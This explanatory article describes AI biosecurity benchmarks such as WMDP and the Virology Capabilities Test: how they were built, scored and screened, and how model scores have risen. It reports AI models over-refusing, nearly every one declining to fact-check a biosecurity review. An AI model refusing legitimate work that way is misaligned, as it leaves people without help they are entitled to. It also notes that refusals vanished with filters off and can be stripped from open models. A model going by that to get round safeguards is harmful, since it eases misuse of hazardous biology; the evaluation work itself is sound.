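# Biosecurity benchmarks for AI models: WMDP, the Virology Capabilities Test and the rules for using them

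## What hazardous-knowledge benchmarks are and why they exist

A hazardous-knowledge benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that estimates how much an AI model knows that could help someone do serious harm. In biology, the best-known examples are WMDP, a public multiple-choice test, and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a restricted test of practical laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the models tested are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Testers give different models the same questions, compare their scores with those of human specialists, and use the results to help decide how closely to guard a model. The questions cover topics near dangerous knowledge but leave out the most dangerous part, so the scores are a proxy for that knowledge rather than a direct measure of it.

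### Dual-use biology and the worry about AI

*Biosecurity in an age of open science* separates biosafety, which concerns accidents such as laboratory leaks, from biosecurity, which concerns deliberate misuse. These benchmarks deal with biosecurity. The field is difficult because much of its knowledge is dual use, meaning the same facts help both people who develop vaccines and people who want to spread disease. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) found no clear line between safe and hazardous findings, because a wide range of findings carry some degree of hazard.

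The leading case of hazardous knowledge dates from 2001, when Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations reported that an altered mousepox virus, a relative of smallpox, killed even vaccinated mice. Some experts thought the paper should never have appeared, while others thought it had done a service by showing that vaccines alone might not be enough and prompting work on drugs.

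AI matters to biosecurity because a language model can gather scattered published knowledge and explain it to someone who lacks the training to find or follow it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) divides the threat into wider access to existing dangers and the opening of new areas of biology. In October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, warned that AI could change the biological weapons threat (EconoTimes, *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks*, 2026).

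The dispute over how much a model could help is largely about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people seldom write down and usually learn by doing or from a colleague. An example is a baker's feel for when dough needs more water. Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that this know-how, together with the organisation needed to combine many skills, has been the main obstacle in past weapons programmes. A Soviet plant that received extensive written protocols and samples still took five years to produce an anthrax weapon, and it needed the original designers on site. On this view, a chatbot only adds more written instructions, and a novice cannot tell which of them are wrong.

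Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reply that people can put much of this supposedly tacit knowledge into words. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and warn that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier create false confidence. The Soviet case is good evidence that documents have limited power, but weaker evidence about a tool that answers follow-up questions. Sundaram, in *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats*, raises the same doubt about interactive instruction, though she also calls the move from design to physical testing a significant pinch point. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the transcripts of a 2025 laboratory trial and found that the models had often given novices incorrect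 advice. Missing know-how was therefore not the only barrier, and better models can remove the barrier of bad advice.

### Why nobody tests with real weapons knowledge

Testing directly whether a model knows how to make a weapon would require someone to write down the correct answers. A complete set of questions and answers would amount to a manual, and a leak would do the harm that the test was meant to prevent. Lewis and colleagues use the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from spreading true information. For example, the door code of a chemical store is harmless on a card in the manager's wallet but hazardous on a public website. The Biological Weapons Convention also rules out the most direct experiment, which would be to have people try to develop a weapon with and without AI.

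Li and colleagues therefore wrote questions about precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous knowledge. A precursor is something a person must learn first, a neighbour is a similar topic just outside the sensitive area, and a component is one part of a larger whole. Li and colleagues also sort knowledge into three bands, with general biology in green, specialised topics such as expert-level virology in yellow, and weapons instructions in red. The questions come from the yellow band.

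A question about a routine laboratory failure can serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. In one example, a student sorts DNA by size on a gel and then sees nothing, not even the marker bands that should appear whatever the sample contains. The test-taker chooses from four possible causes. The missing bands point to a problem with the staining or the running of the gel, not with the student's sample. Someone who spots this can probably rescue other experiments too, including hazardous ones deliberately left out of the test.

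A model that fails such questions probably lacks the more advanced knowledge, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model that passes may still be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps a weapon requires. Even a low score is reassuring only if testers used suitable prompts, tools and settings to get the model's best performance, a process they call elicitation. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* adds that wrongly clearing a dangerous model could do vastly more harm than wrongly restricting a safe one.

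### Baselines, saturation and uplift

Suppose a model answers 60% of a hundred blank-gel questions correctly. That score is hard to interpret without an expert baseline, which is the score working technicians get on the same questions. If they average 40%, the model's 60% looks impressive. The comparison also depends on how many questions each specialist answered, since specialists often answer only a portion of them. SecureBio, the research organisation behind the VCT, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026. On one test of rare biological knowledge, the model outscored every specialist except one, who had answered two questions.

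If every new model scores 98% on the gel questions, the test is saturated and no longer distinguishes between the models. Biology tests have saturated quickly. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the three tests that AI companies cited most often among those with published methods, though not necessarily published questions. They judged two of the three largely saturated by June 2025, with the VCT as the exception. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many individual tasks were no longer informative, but that a group of hard tasks still distinguished between models and accounted for most of the recent gains.

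Uplift is how much better people perform with a model than with other resources. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) uses internet-only resources as the comparison. If 8 out of 20 students repair the gel with a search engine and 12 out of 20 do so with a model as well, the uplift is 20 percentage points. A model that answers correctly may still produce no uplift, either because the students would have found the answer anyway or because they cannot carry out the repair.

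### The kinds of evaluation

A benchmark is one way to examine a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, published a taxonomy in December 2024 that separates tests of a model from studies of the people who use it. In practice, evaluators work with five kinds of evidence.

Benchmarks measure what a model can answer. They can be repeated and usually run automatically. SecureBio estimates that a new one costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, compared with millions for a large laboratory trial. It likens benchmarks to test-tube studies in drug discovery, which fall between theory and clinical trials in cost and persuasiveness.

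Agentic tasks measure what a model can do when it has software tools and must complete several steps by itself, such as writing the program that drives a pipetting robot. A model that answers questions well may still fail at these tasks. EconoTimes reports that the UK AI Security Institute found models performed better on biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish. Testers can keep such tasks safe by using harmless organisms. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a simulated laboratory task in which OpenAI's model had to modify three benign stand-in organisms.

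In expert red-teaming, specialists pose as misusers and probe the model in open conversation, following up whatever looks promising. Three biologists with doctorates spent about 22 hours doing this for the GPT-5.5 assessment. One model version proposed a series of experiments that largely matched a real study that was still unpublished, a sign of research judgement that a fixed list of questions could easily miss. The method depends heavily on who does the probing, and in this case frequent refusals hid part of the model's knowledge.

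A safeguard test measures whether a model withholds help that it could give. SecureBio describes its BioTIER test in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026). The test's 542 prompts fall into three tiers: topics to restrict, topics for verified researchers, and biology that should be open to everyone. The last tier is included because refusing too much is also a failure. For example, when Turner asked AI agents to fact-check his review article on biosecurity, nearly every model he tried refused at some point.

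Safeguards can change while the underlying model stays the same, so a tester who sees only refusals learns nothing about the model's ability. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares versions of one OpenAI model under different protections. The versions with full protections always refused a sensitive design task, but an early version with the external filters switched off rarely did. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an update that refused every time.

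Human uplift trials come closest to measuring what people care about, which is how much a model would help someone in practice. Researchers give all participants the same task, at a computer or a laboratory bench, let only some of them use the model, and compare the outcomes. The results apply only to those participants, that task and that model, and they start to go out of date as soon as a stronger model appears.

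None of the five measures biological risk directly, as stated in *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organisation. To infer risk from a result, an analyst has to specify the attacker, where they would use the model and how harm would follow, then show that the measured ability removes an obstacle to that harm or makes the harm worse. If the obstacle is access to materials or a laboratory, a higher score on a knowledge test may change the risk very little. Evidence that a model can diagnose failed experiments may count for more, because the model could help someone get past a step that would otherwise have stopped them.

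### Open tests and secret tests

Li and colleagues published WMDP because most earlier tests of this kind were private and each covered only a few routes to harm. Outsiders could not use the private tests to compare models or develop protections. With an open test, anyone can read the questions, dispute the answers and repeat the scoring. But AI companies train models on text from the internet, so a model may score well on a published test from memory, a problem called contamination. Test owners check for it with canary strings, which are unique markers that reveal when a dataset has entered training data, and holdout sets, which are questions they share with nobody.

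Keeping a test secret keeps its questions out of models' training data, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the test. Ho and Berg give an example from Anthropic's account of a trial with its model Claude Opus 4. The company set one threshold for significant added risk at five times the performance of people who had only the internet, which it put at 25%. That makes the threshold 125%, but the account did not give the range of possible scores. Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy protects the public, but publishing a scoring range would pose little risk, and companies have a motive to test less rigorously when a bad result would bring extra restrictions.

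This tension is hard to escape because the more closely a question resembles a real step towards harm, the more useful its result is and the stronger the reason to keep the question secret. Using unpublished data partly avoids contamination. OpenAI's Bio-Probe, which Turner also describes, tests whether a model can predict the outcomes of 21 experiments that seven academics had not yet made public. A model could not have memorised the answers from the internet, but outsiders cannot check the marking. SecureBio favours sharing private tests with outside auditors, which would reduce the problem but not solve it.

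In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin but withheld its genetic sequence because no antitoxin existed. This limited the number of groups who could work on a treatment. When other laboratories did receive the strain, their results contradicted the original claims about its sequence and its resistance to antitoxins. Lewis and colleagues take the episode as a warning that too much caution can make a risk harder to assess accurately. However, Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* cautions that even a report on an evaluation can draw attention to ways of misusing AI.

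### Who builds, runs and uses the tests

A consortium of academics and technical consultants created WMDP, led by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company. SecureBio builds question tests, agentic tasks and safeguard tests, and examines models for their developers before release. It gained access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before OpenAI released the model. RAND, an American research institute, analyses benchmark results across many models.

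AI companies are the main users of these benchmarks, and they also write their own tests. Ho and Berg found that benchmarks made up roughly 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They found no published information on such testing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek as of June 2025. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* later listed xAI, along with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, among the companies that cite its tests in their safety documents.

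Governments run evaluations through bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under their earlier names, the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024. NTI and Concordia AI now convene evaluators from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, who have developed their methods separately, with little technical exchange. As a result, their findings on the same model can appear to conflict just because they used different settings. For example, the amount of reasoning a model does before it answers can change its score, and evaluators do not always report this setting.

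## How WMDP was built and what its biology questions measure

The Center for AI Safety and its partners released WMDP in March 2024, after a White House executive order of October 2023 called for research into whether AI could help people develop biological, chemical and other weapons. Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 building the benchmark, with contributors from about twenty universities, companies and nonprofits.

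Li and colleagues designed WMDP both to measure hazardous knowledge and to serve as a target for unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. A developer who unlearns what WMDP covers should still have a model that knows about vaccines and laboratory safety, so the question writers concentrated on knowledge that helps an attacker more than a defender. WMDP-Bio, the biology part, is therefore a poor guide to how good a model is at biology in general.

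### From a threat model to a list of topics

Li and colleagues began with a threat model, a description of how someone might cause harm and what they would have to do at each stage. Their model for biology starts with planning, moves through a loop of designing, building, testing and learning from the results, and ends with release. The loop is standard in biotechnology, including vaccine development, so the stages alone cannot separate harmful knowledge from useful knowledge. The researchers had to separate them by choosing topics within each stage.

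WMDP's developers concentrated on agents that spread from person to person, such as influenza and smallpox, because they expected advances in synthetic biology to increase the risk from these agents most. Less of the material covers agents that kill but do not spread this way, such as anthrax. In the current version, 233 questions concern research that makes existing pathogens more transmissible or more harmful. Another 228 cover dual-use virology, 228 cover viral vectors (viruses altered to carry genes into cells), and 135 cover how access to pathogens might widen. The remaining 449 cover past biological weapons and terrorism, and reverse genetics, which means studying viruses by changing their genes.

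Some of these choices are debatable. Many gene therapies use viral vectors, and Li and colleagues acknowledge the medical benefits. They included the topic because they judged that the general public would gain little from wide access to the details and that some people could misuse them. A gene therapy researcher who relies on a chatbot might disagree.

Li and colleagues also left deliberate gaps in the coverage because they decided they could not list every dual-use area in a public test. For the release stage, they relied on published history and added nothing about pandemic agents. Their explanation of how the topics match the chain covers every stage except design. A model could therefore have considerable knowledge of a sensitive area that WMDP doesn't test.

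The WMDP paper notes that even a person with little skill could find most of the material for the building stage through routine online sources. This is a good reason to think publishing the questions does little harm, but it also limits what a correct answer can show. A model that repeats what a search engine could find may give its user very little uplift.

### How a harmless question can stand in for a dangerous one

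Within those topics, the questions come only from the middle of three hazard levels, the yellow band, which lies between general biology and weapons instructions (the red band). WMDP's developers hope that a model's yellow-band knowledge rises and falls with its red-band knowledge, so that testers can estimate the second by measuring the first. Such a link is plausible because yellow-band knowledge can be a precursor to red-band knowledge, closely related to it, or a component of it.

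Suppose a bank wants to know whether a printer could forge its notes, but does not want to write a forger's manual to find out. It could ask about a precursor, such as how engraved printing plates work, which a forger has to learn early on. It could ask about a neighbour, such as copying gift vouchers, which takes a similar skill but has lower stakes. Or it could ask how papermakers produce a watermark, which is one component of a banknote.

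Li and colleagues give an example of each from a different field. In biology, published research on enhancing known pathogens is a precursor to developing new ones, so a model that lacks the earlier knowledge should also lack much of the later knowledge. In chemistry, a single topic such as obtaining materials can contain both harmless and highly sensitive questions, and the researchers collected questions close to the boundary. In cybersecurity, an attack program has several parts, some of which also occur in legitimate software, and the researchers wrote questions about the parts that are mainly useful for attack.

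The link between what the questions test and the ability to cause harm can fail in several ways. Questions about precursor knowledge will overstate what some people can do, just as many printers understand engraving but could not forge a banknote. Questions about a neighbouring topic are informative only to the extent that it resembles the dangerous one. Questions about components leave out the work of putting the parts together, which was much of the difficulty in the Soviet anthrax case. These problems don't make the method unreasonable, but somebody has to check the link with data.

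### Writing and screening the questions

Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, using the threat models to work out what an attacker would need to know. Many of the biology questions came from open-access research papers. Some ask for a fact from such a paper, while others ask which kind of laboratory test measures a given property of a virus, or what happened in a past weapons programme. According to Li and colleagues, some also touch on tacit knowledge, such as working out why an experiment failed.

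Every question has one correct answer and three wrong ones, so a computer can mark the test without a biologist, and anyone who repeats it can use the same answer key. However, a model that knows nothing will still get about 25% by guessing. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality.

In a separate screening for danger, Li and colleagues asked specialists to flag any question that seemed sensitive, and immediately removed every flagged question. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts then examined each question in those subjects. Outside lawyers reviewed the whole publication for compliance with US export-control law.

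This procedure was fairly cautious, since one objection was enough to remove a question. But the specialists relied on their own ideas of what was risky rather than a shared written standard, so a different group might have removed different questions. Checking questions one at a time also reveals little about the risk of publishing them together. Even if each question is harmless alone, a reader can learn from a list of over a thousand which subjects biosecurity specialists worry about. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark could inadvertently serve as a roadmap for misuse, and offer the screening as their answer to that risk.

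### Why two sets of figures are in circulation

The first version of WMDP had 4,157 questions, of which 1,520 were on biology. The version researchers use now has 3,668, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The revision removed 489 questions, including 247 on biology, or about one in six of the original biology questions. Li and colleagues give no reason for the cut.

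The launch announcement by Li and colleagues on the Center for AI Safety's website still gives a total of 4,157 questions, while their peer-reviewed paper, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024, gives 3,668. The dataset confirms the lower total. *WMDP Benchmark*, the Hugging Face page from which the Center for AI Safety distributes the questions, lists about 3,670 rows and a last update on 27 April 2024. Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, part of a library of ready-made tests from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, also uses the 3,668-question set, and its maintainers were still updating the software in February 2026.

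The difference matters when comparing results from different dates. If the 247 missing questions were unusually easy or had faulty answers, a model's percentage would change between versions even though the model had not. A result from the spring of 2024 is hard to interpret without the number of questions used.

### The check against 122 withheld questions

During screening, Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions because the content was too sensitive, and kept them as a private set. If WMDP-Bio is a good proxy for more hazardous knowledge, a model should do about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, and a model that loses the knowledge tested by the public questions should also lose the knowledge tested by the private ones.

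Li and colleagues tried this with Zephyr-7B, a small open model from 2023. It scored 63.7% on the public biology questions before they applied their unlearning method and 31.2% afterward, which is not far above guessing. Both times, its score on the 122 private questions was similar.

The result supports the fairly narrow claim that the questions experts considered too dangerous to publish were not noticeably harder for this model than the published ones, so the screening did not leave a noticeably easier public set. Unlearning also reduced the model's knowledge of both the public and the withheld questions, although the developers had trained it only on related research papers and not on either set of questions.

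The comparison is much weaker evidence that WMDP scores track dangerous ability in general, because it involves only two versions of one model. The set of 122 questions is also small. By the usual formula, a score of 64% on that many questions has a margin of error of more than eight percentage points in each direction, so the comparison could have missed a moderate gap between the two sets.

The two sets are also closely related, since the same project produced both from the same threat models and in the same four-option format. Their scores would probably agree even if neither set predicted how well models do on other kinds of task. Testing whether WMDP predicts this would require comparing many models' WMDP scores with their results on tasks of a different kind, written by other people.

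Li and colleagues call WMDP a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous knowledge, which fits the experiment, at least for Zephyr-7B. They also write that they have shown empirically that models with lower scores are less capable of malicious use. The experiment does not show this, because nobody in it used a model to carry out a task.

### What high and low scores mean

According to the WMDP paper, a low score is more informative than a high one, because a model can know separate facts without being able to combine them. Similarly, someone who knows none of the words on a foreign-language vocabulary test cannot follow a conversation, but knowing all of them may not be enough to hold one.

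A WMDP score has to be corrected for guessing before it can be interpreted. If a model knows a fraction *k* of the answers and guesses at random among the four options on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 62.5% therefore corresponds to knowing half the answers, and Zephyr-7B's 31.2% after unlearning corresponds to knowing about 8%. This is a simplification that, if anything, overstates what a model fully knows, because a model that can rule out one or two options will guess better than chance.

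Even with good elicitation, a low score is reassuring only for the topics that the test covers, and WMDP-Bio has gaps by design.

Li and colleagues point out that a model may score highly because it has memorised key facts without understanding them, and that multiple-choice questions cannot be used to distinguish memorisation from understanding. They expect this to be a particular problem in biology, because the open-access papers behind many of the questions were probably in the models' training data.

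How much memorisation matters depends on what the model memorised. If it memorised the original research paper, it could pass the fact on to a user, so the score is a fair measure of that piece of knowledge, but it does not show that the model could reason about an unfamiliar problem. If it memorised the published WMDP questions with their answers, the score is contaminated and may reflect no usable knowledge. A model may also be able to answer some questions from clues in the wording of the options, without any biology. Li and colleagues suggest that future tests use papers published after a model's training data ends, or questions whose answers are difficult to look up.

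Choosing from four options is also easier than producing an answer unprompted. A person in a laboratory does not get a list of four possible explanations that is guaranteed to include the right one. The WMDP paper acknowledges that a correct choice does not show that the model would give a user the information in a helpful form when it was needed, and suggests that tests based on open-ended conversation might suit future models better.

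The questions have also not changed since April 2024, so they don't cover techniques that appeared later. Li and colleagues warn that relying on WMDP alone could create a false sense of safety after unlearning, because a developer could remove the knowledge the test covers and leave newer or untested knowledge in place.

### Does knowledge matter if materials are the obstacle?

A common objection to this approach is that attackers are limited by access to reagents, equipment and biological samples rather than by knowledge, and that a model able to answer every WMDP-Bio question could not supply any of these.

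Li and colleagues reply that material obstacles may not last. Laboratories are becoming more automated, companies run experiments for paying customers, and community laboratories have opened up techniques that once required a university post. They add that some kinds of knowledge make equipment and supplies easier to obtain. Finally, they argue that if a few people will get past the material obstacles regardless, the expected harm depends on what those people know how to do.

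The banknote example shows how that last argument works. Suppose one in fifty would-be forgers can get the right paper. Teaching all fifty to print a £50 note instead of a £5 note makes the expected loss ten times as large, even though the paper is as scarce as before. But if nobody can get the paper, the teaching makes no difference. The argument therefore depends on some people being able to get the materials, and Li and colleagues present it only as a first approximation.

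Their point that knowledge can loosen the material constraint seems the most persuasive, because it does not depend on a forecast. The claim about automation and outsourcing is a prediction whose strength depends on how well suppliers and contract laboratories check their customers. The replies give good reasons to measure knowledge, but they do not provide a way to convert a WMDP score into a probability of harm.

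### Scores in 2024 and since

OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model when WMDP came out, scored 82.2% on the biology questions, 64.7% on chemistry and 55.3% on cybersecurity. Li and colleagues treated GPT-4's results as the upper bound for the models they were studying and did not compare them with human specialists' scores. Ho and Berg later took a human baseline for WMDP-Bio from a 2025 study by Dev and colleagues.

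Smaller models scored nearly as well. Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B, two models that anyone could download, each scored about 75%. A few months later OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, which was cheaper and less capable than its main models. It scored 76.7%, according to AVID (2025), a public database of AI vulnerabilities. The table also gives the share of questions each model would have answered correctly without guessing, assuming it guessed at random on the rest.

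| Model | Score on WMDP-Bio | Share known, after allowing for guessing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% | 52% | Li and colleagues |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% | 66% | Li and colleagues |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% | 67% | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-4o mini | 76.7% | 69% | AVID |
| GPT-4 | 82.2% | 76% | Li and colleagues |

Differences of a few points between scores may be unreliable, because the testers did not all collect answers in the same way. It is still clear that the biology questions left little room for improvement from the start, since a small open model could already answer about half of them without guessing. If a few per cent of the questions have a disputed or mistaken answer, the highest score a model can realistically reach is below 100%, which leaves even less room.

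Scores on different tests also cannot be compared directly. GPT-4 scored 58.2% on the virology section of MMLU, a general test of exam-style questions. This was lower than its score on WMDP's biology questions, which are supposed to be more specialised. The difficulty of a multiple-choice question depends heavily on its wording and on how plausible the wrong answers are, as well as on how advanced its subject is.

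WMDP was one of the two tests that Ho and Berg judged largely saturated by June 2025. In its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), a public report on the model's abilities and safeguards, xAI rated Grok 4's biology abilities well above those of human experts. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a leading model in late 2026 would be expected to score high on WMDP-Bio. A low score would mainly suggest that the developer had removed the relevant knowledge from the model or that the test had gone wrong.

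One use that Li and colleagues suggested for WMDP was to pick out models that score above some threshold for a fuller examination, for instance by biosecurity experts who probe them in conversation. That would have been an easy way to sort models in 2024, when scores ranged more widely. Today almost every leading model would cross any sensible threshold, so WMDP would no longer help an evaluator decide which of them to examine first.

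Companies still run WMDP. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) lists it as one of seven tests of biological and chemical ability, alongside the VCT and a written-answer test of laboratory protocols. WMDP costs little to run, has results going back to 2024, and still distinguishes small models from large ones. To tell the strongest models apart, evaluators need questions that specialists find difficult.

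## The Virology Capabilities Test and other expert-level tests

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures whether a model can help troubleshoot virology experiments, a skill that WMDP-Bio tests only occasionally. Most WMDP questions concern theory, which models became good at before troubleshooting. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, OpenAI's late-2024 model o1 scored about 87% on WMDP, compared with 60% for human experts. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 33.6% on the VCT, though that was still better than most virologists.

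### Writing questions that a search cannot answer

Each VCT question describes a situation in a virology laboratory, often with an image, and the test-taker has to work out what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's post *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the questions take this form because much practical work consists of interpreting ambiguous results, often by eye, which takes tacit knowledge. The virologist who wrote the post spent much of a doctorate showing pictures of cells and gels to other researchers, each of whom knew one technique especially well.

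Sixty-eight virologists wrote more than 500 questions for the Virology Capabilities Test, drawing on their own laboratory experience. Each had done at least a year of graduate-level research, and the average was nearly six years. Other experts then reviewed and edited each question, without either side knowing the other's identity. Next, people without the expertise tried to answer the questions using web search, and SecureBio removed the ones they could answer. This left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

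The VCT's search filter addresses a weakness of WMDP, because a correct VCT answer requires more than the non-experts who tested the questions could look up. However, the filter depends on who searched and what tools they had, and search engines now include language models.

The questions cover virology methods that someone could misuse, along with closely related ones. SecureBio left out general molecular and cell biology, and a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous. Laboratories use every technique in the test for beneficial work, so a VCT score, like a WMDP score, is only a proxy.

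### Marking questions with several right answers

A VCT-style question about the blank gel might list six statements instead of four causes with one right answer. The statements might include that an expired stain could explain the result, that a degraded sample could explain it, and that staining the gel again would help to find the cause. The test-taker has to select every true statement and no false ones.

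Real VCT questions in this format have four to ten statements. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that anyone can download, sets out the marking rule as a formula:

accuracy = (1/*N*) × Σ **1**[*Ŝᵢ* = *Sᵢ*]

*N* is the number of questions, *Sᵢ* is the set of correct statements for question *i*, and *Ŝᵢ* is the set the model selected. The bracketed term is 1 if the two sets match exactly and 0 otherwise, so a single wrong choice gives a score of 0 for that question.

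Guessing rarely works under this rule. A question with four statements has 16 possible selections and one with ten has 1,024, so a random selection is right between 0.1% and 6% of the time, compared with 25% on WMDP.

The rule also makes scores understate what test-takers know. If every question had seven statements and a test-taker judged each one correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, the expected score would be *p*⁷. Someone who judged 80% of the statements correctly would score 21%, and someone who judged 93% correctly would score 60%. Real questions vary in length, and mistakes tend to cluster, but the calculation shows how a competent specialist can score near 20% and how a modest advantage on single statements can nearly triple the score.

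SecureBio can also ask the questions in an open-ended format. Test-takers then get no help from a list of options, but someone has to judge whether each written answer is right.

### Why virologists score about 22%

To get an expert baseline, SecureBio gave each virologist questions matched to the specialities they had named. The virologists averaged 22.1%, even though they could use the internet, as Ho and Berg point out. The matching makes this a demanding comparison, because nobody lost marks on methods they had never used. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had been given.

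Each answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and individual experts were worse at identifying that consensus than SecureBio had expected. Their low average therefore does not mean that they are bad at virology. Models were surprisingly good at identifying the consensus, which SecureBio attributes to their having absorbed the views of many specialists from scattered papers, forums and patents.

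If that is right, a single virologist is a weak comparison for a model that in effect draws on the knowledge of hundreds. Scientists in real laboratories ask colleagues when they get stuck. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, has backed a comparison between models and groups of experts working together on the VCT, which would show more clearly whether a model adds anything to a well-staffed laboratory. For a person with no colleagues to ask, the single expert may be the more relevant comparison.

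The answer keys cause another difficulty. SecureBio found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the experts' key. Because the key is based on expert agreement, the test cannot show whether the models or the experts are right. As scores rise, these disputes will make up a growing share of the apparent errors.

Some people object that anyone able to describe a failed experiment in such detail must already know a fair amount of virology. SecureBio partly accepts this but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can get a beginner far enough to run into such problems. The VCT cannot test that claim, because every question includes a clear description written by an expert.

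SecureBio asked some of the experts whether a model that matched their performance would make them more productive, and almost all expected large gains. None of them was using a language model at work at the time.

### VCT-v2 and the two sizes in circulation

Sources give two sizes for the VCT because it has two versions. The original has 322 questions. The 24 July 2026 release of VCT-v2, which Reflection AI used, has 279, and 172 of them need an image. The other 107 are text only, six more than in the original, so SecureBio must have added or rewritten some questions as well as removing others.

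SecureBio describes VCT-v2 as more resistant to shortcuts, which are ways of reaching the right answer without knowing the subject. Multiple-response questions are vulnerable to shortcuts because their wording can give answers away. For example, true statements may be longer and more carefully qualified than false ones, or the writers may make most of the statements true. A model that picks up on such patterns scores higher without giving better advice, so an evaluator could overestimate its laboratory skill.

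GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both the original VCT and VCT-v2. This is mildly reassuring about the older results, since a large drop on VCT-v2 would have suggested that the model had relied on shortcuts in the original. But the questions also changed, and if the new ones are easier, they could have hidden a drop.

The human baseline has changed little. It is 21.6% in SecureBio's current chart for the original test, and Reflection AI reports 21.1% for the text-only questions in VCT-v2.

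### Scores from 2023 to late 2026

SecureBio's chart of VCT scores begins with models from late 2023. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first to beat the median virologist. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work, Cai says that OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the median. Both models came out before the reasoning models of late 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best score on the text-only questions more than quadrupled in about three years to May 2025.

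SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and its other assessments supply the later figures in this table, all of them for the original test.

| Model | Date | VCT score | Virologists it outperformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spring 2025 | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% | All |
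| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | About 54% | All |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | About 61% | Far above the median |

The best score rose by about eight points in the year after o3 and by about nine points in the next seven months. The comparison is slightly uneven because the GPT-6.2 Astra figure comes from a pre-release version with OpenAI's external filters switched off. The figure is also refusal-corrected, meaning that SecureBio counted only the questions the model answered.

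Models still miss about four in ten questions on the VCT, so the score can still distinguish strong models from stronger ones. However, GPT-5.5 outperformed every virologist who took part, and a model's percentile among them can't rise any further. An increase in score from 52% to 61% is a real improvement on the test, but the human comparison no longer helps interpret it.

Models that anyone can download are not far behind. Reflection AI compared 13 of them on the text-only questions of VCT-v2. Its own model, Beam, scored 52%, and the highest scorer, GLM-5.2, reached 56.4%. The full test includes images, so these figures aren't exactly comparable with those in the table, but they are more than double the expert baseline. A developer can't withdraw such a model once people have copied it, and users can modify it to remove its refusals.

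### Two tests modelled on the VCT

SecureBio has used the VCT's format for two text-only tests on other parts of biology. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers practical work with pathogens that biosecurity experts consider especially worrying, including certain influenza viruses, coronaviruses and poxviruses. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers methods that almost any molecular biology laboratory needs, such as getting bacteria to take up DNA or detecting a particular protein in a sample. The MBCT score helps an evaluator judge whether a model's skill in virology is specific to that field or part of a broad competence in laboratory work, but a high score alone is little evidence of a risk of misuse.

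Reflection AI used a 100-question version of the HPCT and a 200-question version of the MBCT. The median expert, again answering questions in a chosen speciality, scored below 31% on the HPCT and below 33% on the MBCT. In April 2026 SecureBio measured GPT-5.5 at 64.7% on the HPCT and 56.2% on the MBCT, higher than every expert on both tests. GPT-5.6 Sol reached about 60% on the MBCT in June.

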